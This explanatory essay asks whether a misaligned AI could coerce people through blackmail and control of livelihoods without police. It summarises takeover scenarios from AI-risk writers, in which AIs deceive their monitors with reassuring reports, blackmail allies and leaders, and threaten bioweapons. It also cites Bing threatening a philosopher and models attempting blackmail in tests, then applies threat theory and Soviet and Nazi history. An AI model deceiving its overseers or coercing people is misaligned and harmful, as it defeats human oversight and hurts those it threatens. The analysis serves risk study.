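# Could an AI coerce people without police? Blackmail, threats and control of livelihoods

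## The claim that an AI could coerce people without police

Some AI risk researchers think an AI system could make people obey it by threatening to expose their secrets or take away their work and money. They have in mind a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It would probably operate as an AI agent, which can take many steps, such as sending messages, moving money or publishing text, without a person approving each one.

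The difficulty with the idea is that twentieth-century dictatorships also collected secrets and decided who could work, yet they still kept police, prison camps and armies. A misaligned AI would begin with none of these and could not arrest anybody. Why, then, would people obey it, and why would they keep obeying once they had had time to talk to one another?

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Extortion is any demand that comes with a threat of harm, and blackmail is extortion in which the threatened harm is the release of damaging information. Leverage is anything the coercer can do to the target that the target wants to avoid, and it need not be violent. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a paper on how AI systems can benefit or wrong people, notes that threats work only when they affect something the target values, and that they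 can be implicit or explicit. One of its examples is ransomware, software that locks people out of their files until they pay.

Livelihood control is the power to give or withhold a person's job, credit, housing or access to money. A landlord has a little of this power, and a state that employs everybody has a great deal. An enforcement apparatus consists of people organised to find, seize, hold or hurt those who disobey, such as police, guards and soldiers. Background force is the influence these people can have even when they do nothing, because the target knows that someone could send for them. For example, a tenant may move out after an eviction letter, without any violence, because she knows that bailiffs could remove her.

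### How the coercion would spread

In the strongest form of the claim, the AI coerces people in three steps. First, it acquires leverage. It breaks into mail servers and phones and reads what it finds, or it gains control of the systems through which people receive wages, borrow and pay rent, perhaps because companies handed it that control to save money. Second, it approaches people one at a time with demands that would hurt them less to meet than to refuse. Each person has a reason to keep quiet, so nobody learns how many others have received the same message. Third, it uses the people who gave in to reach those it could not reach before. A network administrator hands over passwords, a bank officer freezes an account, or a personnel manager dismisses someone who would not comply. Other people are then carrying out the AI's threats for it. This is known as third-party punishment, meaning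 harm that comes from an employer, a bank or the neighbours rather than from the coercer.

AI would supply the labour to make existing kinds of threat against many more people. Stevens (2026) argues in *Industrial Scale Blackmail Thanks to Agentic AI* that a human blackmailer can manage a handful of victims, while a criminal using a cluster of AI agents could manage thousands. Getting access to private information might not be a bottleneck either. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that a sufficiently powerful AI could probably compromise any computer system in the world and make sense of the communications it found.

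The first two steps are close to things that criminals already do. The problem is the last one, which requires a frightened person to carry out a precise instruction, tell nobody, and happen to be near the next useful target. A sceptical reader raised a version of this problem in a comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario posted on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wrote that there is a good deal of research on nudging large categories of people, but no evidence that an AI could get particular individuals to do distinct things, with the possible exception of blackmail by an AI that can infer a great deal about its target. The exception is important because shifting average opinion would not help an AI that needs one administrator's password. But it establishes only that blackmail is the right sort of tool, not how often it would work or for how long.

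### A few key people or a whole population

The claim has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that an AI could coerce a few well-placed people for a short time, long enough to get something it needs. Ordinary blackmailers show that this is at least possible. The ambitious version is that an AI could govern a population this way, with millions of people obeying year after year because of what it knows about them and what it could take from them. Only this version would amount to a substitute for police.

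*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, is a clear example of the modest version. Karnofsky assumes AIs that are no cleverer than people but extremely numerous. On his figures, the computing power that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Humans can switch off the servers, so the AIs need property where nobody will do that. They get it through human allies, whom they recruit with deception, sincere promises, blackmail and other threats. The allies rent servers and acquire land in their own names. Threats might also win the cooperation of political leaders, or of executives whose companies run large numbers of AIs. The AIs use the property for factories, robots and weapons research, which give them an army. They then use the army to defeat humanity, by which Karnofsky means that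 people end up dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

The researcher Carl Shulman gave an early and much more detailed account in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his scenario, AIs in a data centre first subvert the software that trains and monitors them, while their developers keep receiving reassuring reports. The AIs have an enormous capacity for thought, but people could still destroy the servers, so Shulman asks how the AIs might use that capacity to gain what he calls hard power, the ability to refuse any human interference. He expects them to begin with methods that need much knowledge and little equipment. They could steal cryptocurrency and use it to hire people, although he grants that tens of billions of dollars would not buy a national army. They could also design a pathogen. An AI that had shown it could kill most of a country's citizens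 would have bargaining power comparable to a nuclear state's, and a government might hesitate to bomb its server farms.

Shulman mentions secrets when he discusses how an AI might bargain with individual leaders. He says the AI would negotiate better than any human politician and would have "probably a ton of secret information" from its hacking. He then adds threats to the leaders' lives. The AI could know where a leader is at a given moment, and with illicit money it might arrange an assassination or a convincing demonstration that it could. He does not say that the AI would threaten to publish what it knows, and private information about the other side is useful in any negotiation. He mentions it alongside bioweapons, robot forces, and offers of advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind. When Patel also brought up propaganda, Shulman replied that none of it was "a magic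 weapon" and that one had to consider the whole portfolio.

When Shulman discussed how an AI would govern ordinary people, Patel objected that guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan had beaten far better-armed forces. Shulman thought an AI would do better, because the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones would let it detect any rebellion at once. But he was describing a situation in which the government had already surrendered and the AI dominated the territory militarily, so it could kill or subdue anyone it found. He also mentioned an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, a device that people would carry and that an AI could use to kill them remotely. His scenario therefore includes an enforcement apparatus made up of machines.

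More recent statements tend to concern what an AI could do to one person. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, expose and ruin him, and that most people were not too worried because they knew it couldn't. "Now it can," writes Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, because an agent can do anything that a person could do on a computer. He is right that the means of carrying out such a threat now exist, and models have attempted blackmail in developers' tests, but it does not follow that the targets would obey.

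*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI could worsen conflict. Threats might target people directly, for instance with private information extracted by AI surveillance tools, or target the AI systems that act for them, for instance by hacking a system to restrict its resources. Hammond and colleagues warn that if attack improves faster than defence, this sort of conflict could require fewer resources, become more common and be harder to detect. They add that the ability to make binding commitments would help targets as well as those who threaten them, because a target can commit to never giving in. The survey is of limited use for the present question because it excludes misaligned AI from its scope and none of its thirteen case studies concerns the extortion of a person.

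It is harder to find anyone who holds the ambitious version in so many words. Amodei comes nearest. He suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, though he adds that this may not be feasible, and he is writing there about governments that own powerful AI. On AI acting for itself, he finds it unclear whether control requires a physical presence at all, given how much people already do on behalf of others whom they have never met. That is true, but it proves less than it seems to. A clerk who follows emailed orders from a manager she has never seen also has a contract, and a court would make the company honour it. Her obedience leaves open whether remote orders would carry any weight without the institutions behind them. (Whether an AI would want to control people is a separate matter. Amodei thinks that the standard argument for inevitable power-seeking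 mistakes a vague conceptual case for proof.)

### Losing the power to bargain

The claim concerns livelihoods as well as secrets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this part, which involves no blackmailer or plot. It argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well in part because they cannot run without them. Workers earn wages and can strike. Citizens pay taxes and serve in the army, so even an autocrat has to keep enough of them content. If AI comes to do the work, money stops going mainly to workers, strikers can be replaced, and a government that lives on the profits of AI has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to the rulers of oil states, who can buy the loyalty of important groups without taxing the public.

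The paper argues that the natural remedy, in which the state shares out the new wealth, would shift the problem to the state's economic power over its people. Those who live on state payments have lost their economic leverage over the state and depend on it for their income.

By the definition above this is not yet coercion, because nobody has made a demand. People who lose bargaining power have less to withhold, but they don't have to obey. Still, someone who depends on a single payer's monthly transfer for food and rent is very easy for that payer to threaten. The ruler in this argument does have police, however. The payer is a state, with all its means of force, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make its security services stronger. The dependence would also take years to develop, so it would be of little help to an AI that needed obedience soon.

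Critics have also questioned the gradual story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that these scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. If progress stalled while people still did much of the work, they would keep some bargaining power. The two halves of the claim are also in tension, because an AI that has no use for human labour has little reason to coerce people into working, and people can refuse to work for an AI that needs their labour.

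### Rulers and the people they need

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has studied how a small group of people might use AI to seize a country. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he told Daniel Filan that anyone who grabs power today needs help from many other people, which limits what the ruler can do. Supporters want a justification they can rally behind, and officials have ethical standards that make them balk at some policies. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic regime. He thinks sufficiently capable AI could remove this constraint by replacing officials with systems that follow the leader's instructions and, in the extreme case, soldiers with robots. Kulveit and colleagues likewise note that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security apparatus.

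These arguments are about human rulers who acquire AI, but they also suggest that an AI without robots would have difficulty coercing people. It would depend on people more completely than any dictator has, because it would need them to run the power stations, repair the cables and make arrests. The officers in Ghana had guns, but they still could not make the country function when too many people refused to cooperate.

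Davidson also draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh, to explain how coups succeed with so little support. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so the plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have won, to convince each soldier that everyone else has already accepted the new government. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could get the rest to go along this way, provided that they never find out how many of them object. An AI might be very good at faking such a consensus, but the method depends on a public announcement and on people believing that armed men support it. A target of secret threats keeps quiet because he thinks he is alone, so he can't be obeying because he thinks everyone else is. An AI that wanted to govern a population would have to reveal itself sooner or later, and its targets could then tell one another about the threats.

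An AI might get around its need for people to act for it in several ways. It could pay them, as Amodei remarks in a footnote, but payment is not coercion. It could coerce a minister or a general who already commands police or soldiers. Or it could wait until robots could do the work. In the last two cases it would no longer be ruling without force. Coercion through secrets and livelihoods alone would therefore matter most during a limited period, after an AI becomes able to make threats and before it controls any force, directly or through someone else. How much it could achieve in that period depends on how people respond to a serious threat with no police behind it.

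### Five questions for each case

There is evidence on this, because states, employers, private groups and criminals have all made threats of this kind, and recently AI systems have too. The cases differ so much that they can be compared only by asking the same questions about each.

1. What did the coercer threaten to do? Exposure, dismissal and a frozen bank account frighten different people.
2. Who would have carried out the threat? An AI can publish a file by itself, but it cannot evict a family.
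3. What physical force stood behind it, including force that nobody used?
4. How many people complied, and out of how many? The victims who gave in are usually easier to find than those who ignored the demand.
5. How did the arrangement end? If people stopped obeying as soon as the police withdrew, the secrets and the lost jobs had been working in the shadow of force. If they went on obeying, the ambitious version of the claim has a precedent.

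## What makes a threat work, and what police add to it

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force. Someone who uses brute force takes what he wants, while someone who coerces makes another person hand it over. Brute force works only when it is used, but a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, because the target acts to avoid the harm.

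Schelling, an economist who wrote about war, thought that force alone could achieve only what doesn't require the victim's cooperation. In his example of an arrest, a fighter can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the fighter needs a grip that hurts until he does. So even police rely on coercion for much of what they do. An AI can do some things to people without their help, such as emptying a bank account it has broken into. It has to coerce them when it needs something only they can do, like entering a server room or signing an order.

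On Schelling's account, coercion works only if the coercer knows what the target values and the target understands what the coercer wants. Complying must be less bad for the target than the threatened harm. The target also needs assurance that complying will prevent the harm, since someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to obey.

### When a target gives in

In a 1959 lecture, which RAND published in 1968 as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg used "blackmail" to mean coercion of every kind. He described it as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so the victim has reason to doubt that he would do it.

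However, the victim doesn't have to be certain that the threat is real. An article in Slate (2013) about the lecture describes a woman who walked into a bank in December 1958, put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note. The note said that the glass held acid and that the woman would throw it unless she got what she wanted. A teller might think the liquid was probably water and still hand over the money, because refusing would mean risking her own face to protect the bank's money.

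A target gives in to a threat when it thinks punishment is likely enough to make yielding the better choice. Ellsberg calls this threshold the critical risk, and a coercer has to push the target's perceived risk above it. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, Ellsberg (1970) used the idea to explain why American threats worked on the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis but not on North Vietnam two years later. The Soviet leaders could remove their missiles without endangering their regime, so a moderate risk of attack was enough. North Vietnam's leaders cared far more about what they would have had to give up, and they found the American threats less believable.

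Critical risk and assurance fit into one rule. Let H be the harm threatened, measured by what the target would pay to avoid it, and let C be the cost of complying. Let p be the chance that the harm follows a refusal, and q the chance that it happens even after compliance. A target who refuses can expect to lose pH. A target who complies loses C for certain and can still expect to lose qH. A self-interested target therefore complies when pH is greater than C + qH, or in other words when

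(p − q)H > C.

If the coercer always keeps his word, q is zero, and the target gives in once p is greater than the critical risk, C/H.

Suppose a secret would cost its owner 50,000 if it came out, and a blackmailer demands 10,000. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance of publication if he refuses and a 10% chance if he pays. Paying reduces his expected loss from publication by (0.6 − 0.1) × 50,000 = 25,000, which is more than the 10,000 demanded, so he pays. If he trusted the blackmailer less and put the chance of publication after payment at 45%, the reduction would be only 7,500. He would then refuse, even though he still thinks refusing carries a 60% chance of publication.

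| Situation | H | C | p | q | (p − q)H | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demand, fairly good assurance | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25,000 | Comply |
| One demand, poor assurance | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 7,500 | Refuse |
| Target expects three demands | 50,000 | 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25,000 | Refuse |
| The secret has become ordinary | 15,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7,500 | Refuse |

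The third row shows why a blackmailer may struggle to get lasting obedience. A target who foresees more demands counts all of them in C and may refuse the first. A target who considers only the current demand will make the same comparison each time and pay, and after six payments he has spent more than the secret was worth. Compliance can also increase H. A network administrator who hands over a password to hide an affair now has to hide the betrayal of his employer as well.

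The last row concerns coercion on a large scale. If an AI published the secrets of half a town in one week, employers could not dismiss everyone exposed, and each secret would attract less gossip. The next person it threatened would have less to fear. Scale weakens threats of shame much more than threats to money. Freezing someone's bank account does just as much harm when the neighbours' accounts are frozen too, and probably more, because the neighbours can't lend them anything.

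### Threats and promises from an AI

An AI would be well placed to make p high. It would lose almost nothing by publishing a file, so the target has less reason than usual to doubt that it would follow through. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational. A program could bind itself fairly easily by scheduling a release that goes ahead unless someone pays. The target cannot inspect the schedule, but that may not matter. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat may work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener badly, provided that the target believes it.

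Unlike a blackmailer with a single victim, an AI with thousands of targets also has a reason to punish one as a warning to the rest. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis on a website about risks of large-scale suffering, notes that what happens between a threatener and one victim can serve as a signal to others. Ruining one person may persuade many others to comply, even if the AI gains nothing from that person.

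It would have more trouble with q. Blackmail combines a threat with a promise of silence. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on threats between states, explains that people lose something when they carry out a threat that failed or keep a promise that worked. Once the victim has paid, a blackmailer who keeps his promise gives up further payments. A blackmailer with a photograph on film could hand over the negative, but an AI cannot easily show that it has deleted the last copy of a file. If it stole the file from a hacked server, somebody else may have taken it too.

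Controlling someone's livelihood works better in this respect. Someone who obeys and still gets paid has new evidence every month that obedience works, and the AI doesn't have to prove that it has destroyed anything. But it does have to keep control of the payroll, which a company can move to another system, whereas nobody can take back a secret the AI already knows.

### A policy of never paying

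One answer to blackmail is to decide in advance never to pay and to let everyone know. A coercer who believes this has no reason to make a threat. Schelling gives the example of drivers who push into traffic, threatening each other with a collision. The threat is useless against a vehicle with nobody in it. A network administrator who cannot release a password without a colleague's approval is in a similar position, because frightening him alone won't get the coercer the password.

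The policy is much harder to follow for a person who could pay. He suffers all the harm when the secret comes out, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the blackmailer then leaves alone. In the first example above, paying makes him 15,000 better off on average when he has to decide. A coercer who knows this may doubt that he will follow the policy and test it.

Refusal is an even weaker defence when threats are cheap to make. If each attempt costs a human blackmailer 500 in time and risk, and he asks for 10,000, he needs one victim in twenty to pay to break even. An AI agent that can make an attempt for 1 needs only one in ten thousand, so nearly everybody would have to refuse before the threats stopped. A high rate of refusal may also not be enough when the AI needs only one person out of several. If any of twenty administrators could provide access, and each has a 10% chance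 of giving in, the chance that at least one does is about 88%, assuming that they decide independently and nobody raises the alarm.

It is also hard to say which demands a policy of refusal covers. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, an essay from the LessWrong community, defines blackmail by comparison with a default, meaning what would have happened if the other party had decided not to blackmail. Blackmail leaves the victim with two options that are both worse than the default, whereas ordinary bargaining offers something better. Because the default never happens, payoffs alone may not show whether a demand is blackmail or bargaining. A threat to publish a photograph is easy to classify, but an employer's demand that staff work weekends or leave is harder. Someone who treated every such demand as a threat and refused it would soon have trouble keeping any job, so a rule of refusal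 is harder to apply to threats against livelihoods than to threats to reveal secrets.

### Rulers with no force of their own

So far the coercer has been able to carry out the threat himself. In the economics article *One Kind of Power* (1986), Kaushik Basu shows how someone could coerce by making other people do the harm. He imagines a village where a labourer works for a landlord and both buy goods from a merchant. Ordinarily the worst the landlord can do is refuse to hire the labourer, so he has to offer terms at least as good as life without the job. But Basu's landlord also threatens to stop buying from the merchant if the merchant sells anything to a labourer who has turned the landlord down. The landlord is the bigger customer, so the merchant would rather lose the labourer's business.

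The labourer now has to compare the job with a life in which he can neither work for the landlord nor buy from the merchant. Suppose his life is worth 100 to him if he turns down the job but can still buy from the merchant, and 40 if he can do neither. He will accept terms worth 45, which leave him worse off than if he had never met the landlord. Basu compares this to a robbery. A man whose life and watch are together worth 100 to him meets a gunman, and must either give up the watch and be left with 90, or lose his life and be left with 0. The landlord gets a similar result without a gun, by making it known when he will and will not trade.

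An AI that handled purchasing for many companies might do something similar by moving their business away from any bank that served a particular person. But some force is implicit in Basu's model. The labourer never considers taking the merchant's goods without paying, and in a real village that would be partly because somebody would stop him.

The main weakness of the model is the threat against the merchant. Once the labourer has refused, the landlord gains nothing by boycotting a shop that he wants to buy from. Basu quotes this objection from the economist Amartya Sen and calls it a general difficulty with threats. He still uses a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, and does not require every threat to be worth carrying out. Naqvi and Wemhöner published a solution in 1995, but *A new and robust subgame perfect equilibrium* (Magnus Hatlebakk, 2002) criticises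 it for assuming too much rationality. In Hatlebakk's version, the three deal with each other repeatedly, and the merchant receives a share of what the landlord extracts. The merchant therefore cooperates partly because he profits, and an AI without money or business to offer might find merchants hard to recruit.

Hatlebakk (2011), in *Triadic power relations in rural Nepal*, found that the threat becomes credible without repetition if there is one landlord and several merchants, presumably because the landlord can then boycott one shop and use another. He tested the idea on household survey data from Nepal and found support for it. The landlords' influence through merchants depended on how many landlords there were. This is evidence that such pressure affects wages, but not that it could govern a country, and rural Nepal had a state with police.

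Basu's article has a second model, about a king, that comes closer to the ambitious claim. The king takes one unit of goods from everybody and gives nothing back. People count as disloyal if they refuse to pay or if they trade with anyone disloyal. Suppose refusing gives a person a satisfaction of 10, but he loses 2 from the king's punishment and 15 because others shun him. He ends up 7 worse off, so he pays. Without the king's punishment, he would still be 5 worse off. Everyone pays for fear that the others will shun them, so in principle the arrangement doesn't need a king.

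Basu took this picture from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who described a greengrocer putting a communist slogan in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't believe the slogan but expects trouble if he doesn't display it. The superiors who would make trouble for him don't believe it either and would be acting under the same pressure. Basu asks only whether such a system is consistent, not whether Havel described it accurately. The system is consistent, although the country Havel's greengrocer lived in also had secret police.

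Rulers can also use money to set people against each other. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, models how rulers who plunder their countries survive when their subjects could remove them by acting together. In the model, one group has to propose the removal and another has to agree. The ruler responds to a proposal by taxing the proposers punitively and giving the proceeds to the other group. Suppose removing the ruler is worth 30 to each group. If he takes 40 from the proposers and offers 35 of it to the others, the others do better by staying loyal. The first group foresees this and never makes the proposal, so the ruler seldom has to pay anybody. An AI that controlled bank accounts could try the same thing, though rulers normally have people to collect punitive taxes.

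All of these arrangements depend on what people expect of one another. In the example with the king, a person who thinks there is only an even chance that others will shun him counts the loss from being shunned as 7.5 instead of 15. Refusing then leaves him 0.5 better off, even after the king's punishment. Basu notes that merely raising the tribute from one unit to two might make people suspect that others are about to stop paying, and the king could end up with nothing. If one merchant openly serves a labourer whom the landlord has blacklisted and keeps the landlord's business, other merchants learn that the threat was empty. In the divide-and-rule model, people must believe that the ruler will last long enough to pay them.

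A public refusal has this effect only if the person who refuses isn't seriously harmed. If he loses his job and his friends that week, everyone else has more reason to obey than before. So it matters whether a coercer can reliably punish the first few people who refuse in public, including those whom exposure would not hurt.

### What police add

Police officers could also refuse to obey. Basu (2021), in *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, remarks that a traffic officer enforces the speed limit partly because he expects his superior to punish him if he doesn't. So a ruler with police also depends on what officers expect others to do. But officers who obey can do four things that are hard to achieve by threatening to expose secrets or dismiss people.

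Police can hurt people who have no secret and no job to lose. For a pensioner with a paid-off house and a dull past, H is close to zero, so even a fully credible threat of blackmail or job loss won't make her comply. A policeman can threaten her with a cell as easily as he can threaten anyone else. An AI could forge compromising material, but if forgeries became common, people would stop believing genuine material too. It could also threaten her grandson's job. Its best option would often be to look for someone else, since it can examine a great many people and choose the most vulnerable. That would be enough for an AI that needs one password, but an AI trying to govern would still have to deal with the pensioner, and people like her could organise a protest with little to lose.

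Police can also stop people from leaving. Hatlebakk extended Basu's model so that the labourer's wage depends on the distance to outside markets, because someone who can sell his work elsewhere has less to fear from the local landlord. Hatlebakk's working paper treats the difficulty of leaving as a travel cost, but a state can also put guards on the road. An AI could track a person's reputation across any border, which most police forces can't do. But it could control jobs and accounts only through computers it controlled, so people could try to move to employers or banks outside its control, or use cash.

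Third, police protect the coercer. A human blackmailer has to worry that a victim will report or attack him, and even a king is vulnerable while he sleeps. An AI cannot be jailed, and it may have copies in several places. But people can switch off the machines it runs on, so it needs its victims to keep quiet. Threatening many people at once makes that harder. If each target independently has a 1% chance of reporting the threat, an AI that threatens 500 people has a more than 99% chance of being reported. It could arrange for every file it holds on its victims to be released if it stopped running, which would give them a reason to keep it running, but the engineer who can switch it off may not be one of them.

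Finally, police can break up open collective refusal, and a small force may be enough. In a later article, Basu imagines a tyrant facing 10 million citizens who all want him gone. A million protesters would be enough to depose him, and he has room in jail for 10 people. Each citizen values protesting at 100 and would suffer 200 in jail, so each will protest if the chance of jail is below one half. If the tyrant jailed 10 protesters at random, the risk to each would be tiny and everyone would protest. Instead he announces that he will jail the 10 oldest protesters. The 10 oldest citizens stay at home. The next 10 realise that they are now the oldest who might turn up, so they stay at home too, and the same reasoning continues down to the youngest, so nobody protests.

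Basu acknowledges that the full argument requires everyone to know the order of arrest, to know that everyone else knows it, and so on. It also fails with people like Gandhi or Mandela, whose moral commitment is so deep that threats may not move them. An AI might inform people better than a tyrant could, because it could send all 10 million their exact place in the queue. But it would have to do so openly, and recipients would learn how many others were in the same position.

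An AI without police would also have to use exposure or dismissal in place of jail, and these do less because they don't physically restrain anyone. Schelling notes that jail can work as a threat or as physical restraint. A protester in a cell is off the street whether or not his arrest frightens anyone else. Once the AI has published a protester's secrets, he can keep protesting, and it has nothing left to reveal about him. A person whose account it has frozen is in a weaker position, because the AI can still offer to return the money. He needs to eat in the meantime, so how long he can hold out depends on whether other people dare to feed him.

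## How much force Hitler's and Stalin's states used, and the warnings that came later

The dictatorships that knew the most secrets and controlled the most jobs still made mass arrests, which suggests that these powers can't replace police. Stalin's government employed almost everyone in the towns, ran informers across the country and decided who could live where. In 1937 and 1938 its secret police arrested 1,575,259 people, 87% of them on political grounds. The number of people shot rose from 1,118 in 1936 to 681,692 over the next two years. That was more than 900 a day, or about one in every 250 people in the Soviet Union.

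These figures come from *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993), which was published after secret police records became available to historians. Earlier estimates of the executions ranged from 500,000 to 7 million. The records have gaps, because several agencies arrested and sentenced people and none kept a master list, but Getty and colleagues consider the orders of magnitude fairly accurate. Historians were still debating the accuracy and meaning of Soviet repression statistics when Ellman (2002) reviewed them.

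On 1 January 1939, Soviet camps, labour colonies and prisons held 2,022,976 people, about a million more than two years earlier. At least 1,053,829 prisoners died in the camps between 1934 and 1953. Gulag Online's *The scale of Soviet political terror* puts the number of victims for the whole Soviet period at 5.1 to 5.3 million, but the underlying reports count arrests, so they include some priests and members of the old political parties more than once.

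The Soviet state also punished people through their pay. In 1940 more than 1.7 million people received sentences of "corrective work", which usually meant staying in the same job for up to a year and losing up to a quarter of the wage. This control of livelihoods relied on prison, because people could otherwise have avoided the deduction by changing employers. A law of June 1940 punished anyone who left a job without permission with two to four months in prison.

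None of this shows how much force the state needed. The terror's victims included much of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the military high command and the bureaucracy, many of whom would presumably have gone on obeying. A more selective police force might have secured the same obedience with far fewer arrests, as Nazi Germany's Gestapo and the later Soviet KGB seem, at first sight, to have done.

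### The small staff of the Gestapo

The Gestapo, the secret political police, had around 6,500 men in March 1937, or about one for every 10,000 Germans, according to *Gestapo*, an article by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN). Its staff grew to 15,000 by September 1941 and peaked at 31,000 in January 1944, but by then it was also policing much of occupied Europe.

In a review of Frank McDonough's *The Gestapo*, the historian Robert Gellately argues that so few officers could control so many people because they mostly reacted to tips from outside. Many of these tips came from people denouncing a neighbour, a colleague or a relative. Gellately had made the argument at length in a 1990 book based on the Gestapo's files for Würzburg. Hitler complained that Germany was turning into a land of denouncers and snoopers, but the Nazi leaders decided they would rather have too many tips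 than too few.

Other historians thought this picture understated the violence. Eric Johnson, in *Nazi Terror* (1999), studied files from Cologne, Krefeld and the surrounding area. He agreed that the Gestapo had limited manpower, but found that it used its officers selectively, leaving most ordinary Germans alone and treating Jews, communists and other targeted groups with great brutality. An overview by the Historical Association cites similar evidence from Ryan Stackhouse. Reinhard Heydrich, one of the Gestapo's chiefs, ordered his officers to behave professionally towards the German people, while they used brute force on people the Nazis excluded from their racial community.

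The number of Gestapo officers also understates the force available to the regime, which had ordinary police, courts and party paramilitaries too. In March 1933, less than two months after Hitler became chancellor, the Nazis opened a concentration camp at Dachau, where the first prisoners were mainly communists and social democrats. By the end of July the government counted nearly 27,000 people in "protective custody", which meant detention without trial. The camps held only a few thousand prisoners by the middle of the decade, but by then the opposition parties and free trade unions no longer existed. The population that the 6,500 officers watched in 1937 had already seen the regime imprison people who organised against it.

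Denunciations to the Gestapo mattered because an arrest could follow, so we can't infer from the Gestapo's size that information mattered more than force. Cartwright, in *Gestapo*, describes officers who arrested, interrogated, assaulted and imprisoned people with few or no legal restrictions. A neighbour's report raised p, the chance of punishment, while the cells and camps accounted for most of H, the harm that people feared. Germans had also gossiped about one another before 1933, but that gossip could not get anyone sent to Dachau.

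Information did let the regime manage with fewer officers. If neighbours watch one another without pay, the police can spend their time on arrests instead of patrols, and people who don't know who might report them will be careful with everyone. Johnson's evidence fits this, since a force that knows whom to hurt can leave most people alone. An AI that could read everyone's messages wouldn't need denouncers, but without police it would have no way to jail the people it identified.

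The Nazi regime used economic pressure on its own policemen. According to a CIA review of McDonough's history, only a minority of Gestapo officers ever belonged to the Nazi Party, and most of those who joined did so to keep their jobs and pensions. An AI that could threaten policemen's pensions might gain the use of a police force this way.

### A warning talk, step by step

Stalin's police had wanted to be more selective. In February 1934 their chief, Genrikh Yagoda, set the goal of preventing crimes instead of reacting to them. *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour* (Harrison, 2015) explains that they lacked the capacity to do this and ended up imprisoning and killing people who might become criminals. Stalin died in 1953. The KGB took over state security the following year and gradually adopted a milder method called *profilaktika* (prevention). An officer would call in someone who had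 told a political joke or met a foreigner without permission, show that the KGB knew about it, and warn them of worse consequences if they did it again.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Lithuania, because the KGB's central archive in Moscow remains closed. *You Have Been Warned* (Harrison, 2010) uses an internal KGB report to reconstruct one talk, held in Vilnius on 18 October 1978. The subject, Algirdas Aulas, was 34 and ran a section of a radio-electronics design bureau. He had top-secret clearance and was a candidate for Communist Party membership.

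An informer had reported Aulas to the KGB for telling anti-Soviet jokes and praising the American way of life. Officers assigned other informers to the case, and they confirmed the report. The officers then obtained formal statements from his past and present colleagues, which let them confront him with evidence without identifying the informers.

Three officers received Aulas and said they wanted to discuss the causes of his behaviour at work. He first tried to show that he did not tolerate such talk. When they gave him the details, he admitted that he had sometimes repeated jokes, but without hostile intent. He blamed his inexperience as a manager and said he had only been trying to entertain people. The officers warned him not to do it again, and he promised to change. They passed this on to the party committees at his workplace and in his neighbourhood. They also recommended that the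 KGB stop watching him, but their superior ordered another year of surveillance.

He had clear reasons to give in. He could lose his clearance, his career and possibly his liberty, and all he had to do was stop telling jokes. The officers had just shown that they would probably hear about the next joke. He also went home that day and still had a job, which gave him some assurance that he would be safe if he complied. In the notation used for blackmail, H was large, C was tiny, p was high and q was low.

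Harrison writes that the evidence left people isolated as well as frightened, because if the KGB knew what they had said among friends, one of those friends must have informed on them. It was not uncommon for people who had been interviewed to thank the officers for their advice.

The KGB's demands were small, which matters for the claim about AI. It mostly wanted people to stop doing something, and they could comply by keeping quiet. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from compellence, which makes him act, and thought compellence was usually harder. A network administrator who is told to hand over a password faces a much larger C than Aulas did, and may commit a crime by complying.

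Some of the talks were public. In what the KGB called profilaktika "with the public's help", colleagues, teachers or fellow students denounced the offender at a meeting. About 50,700 of the roughly 121,400 warnings the KGB recorded between 1967 and 1974 involved the public in some way. These meetings are a clear example of third-party punishment, although the people who did the shaming also had reasons to fear the KGB.

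### How many people obeyed

In October 1975 Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, sent the party's Central Committee a secret report on the results. Harrison reproduces its main figures, which cover the whole Soviet Union.

| | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 | 1971–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutions for state crimes | 5,413 | 3,251 | 2,456 | 2,423 |
| Preventive warnings | no figure | no figure | 58,298 | 63,108 |
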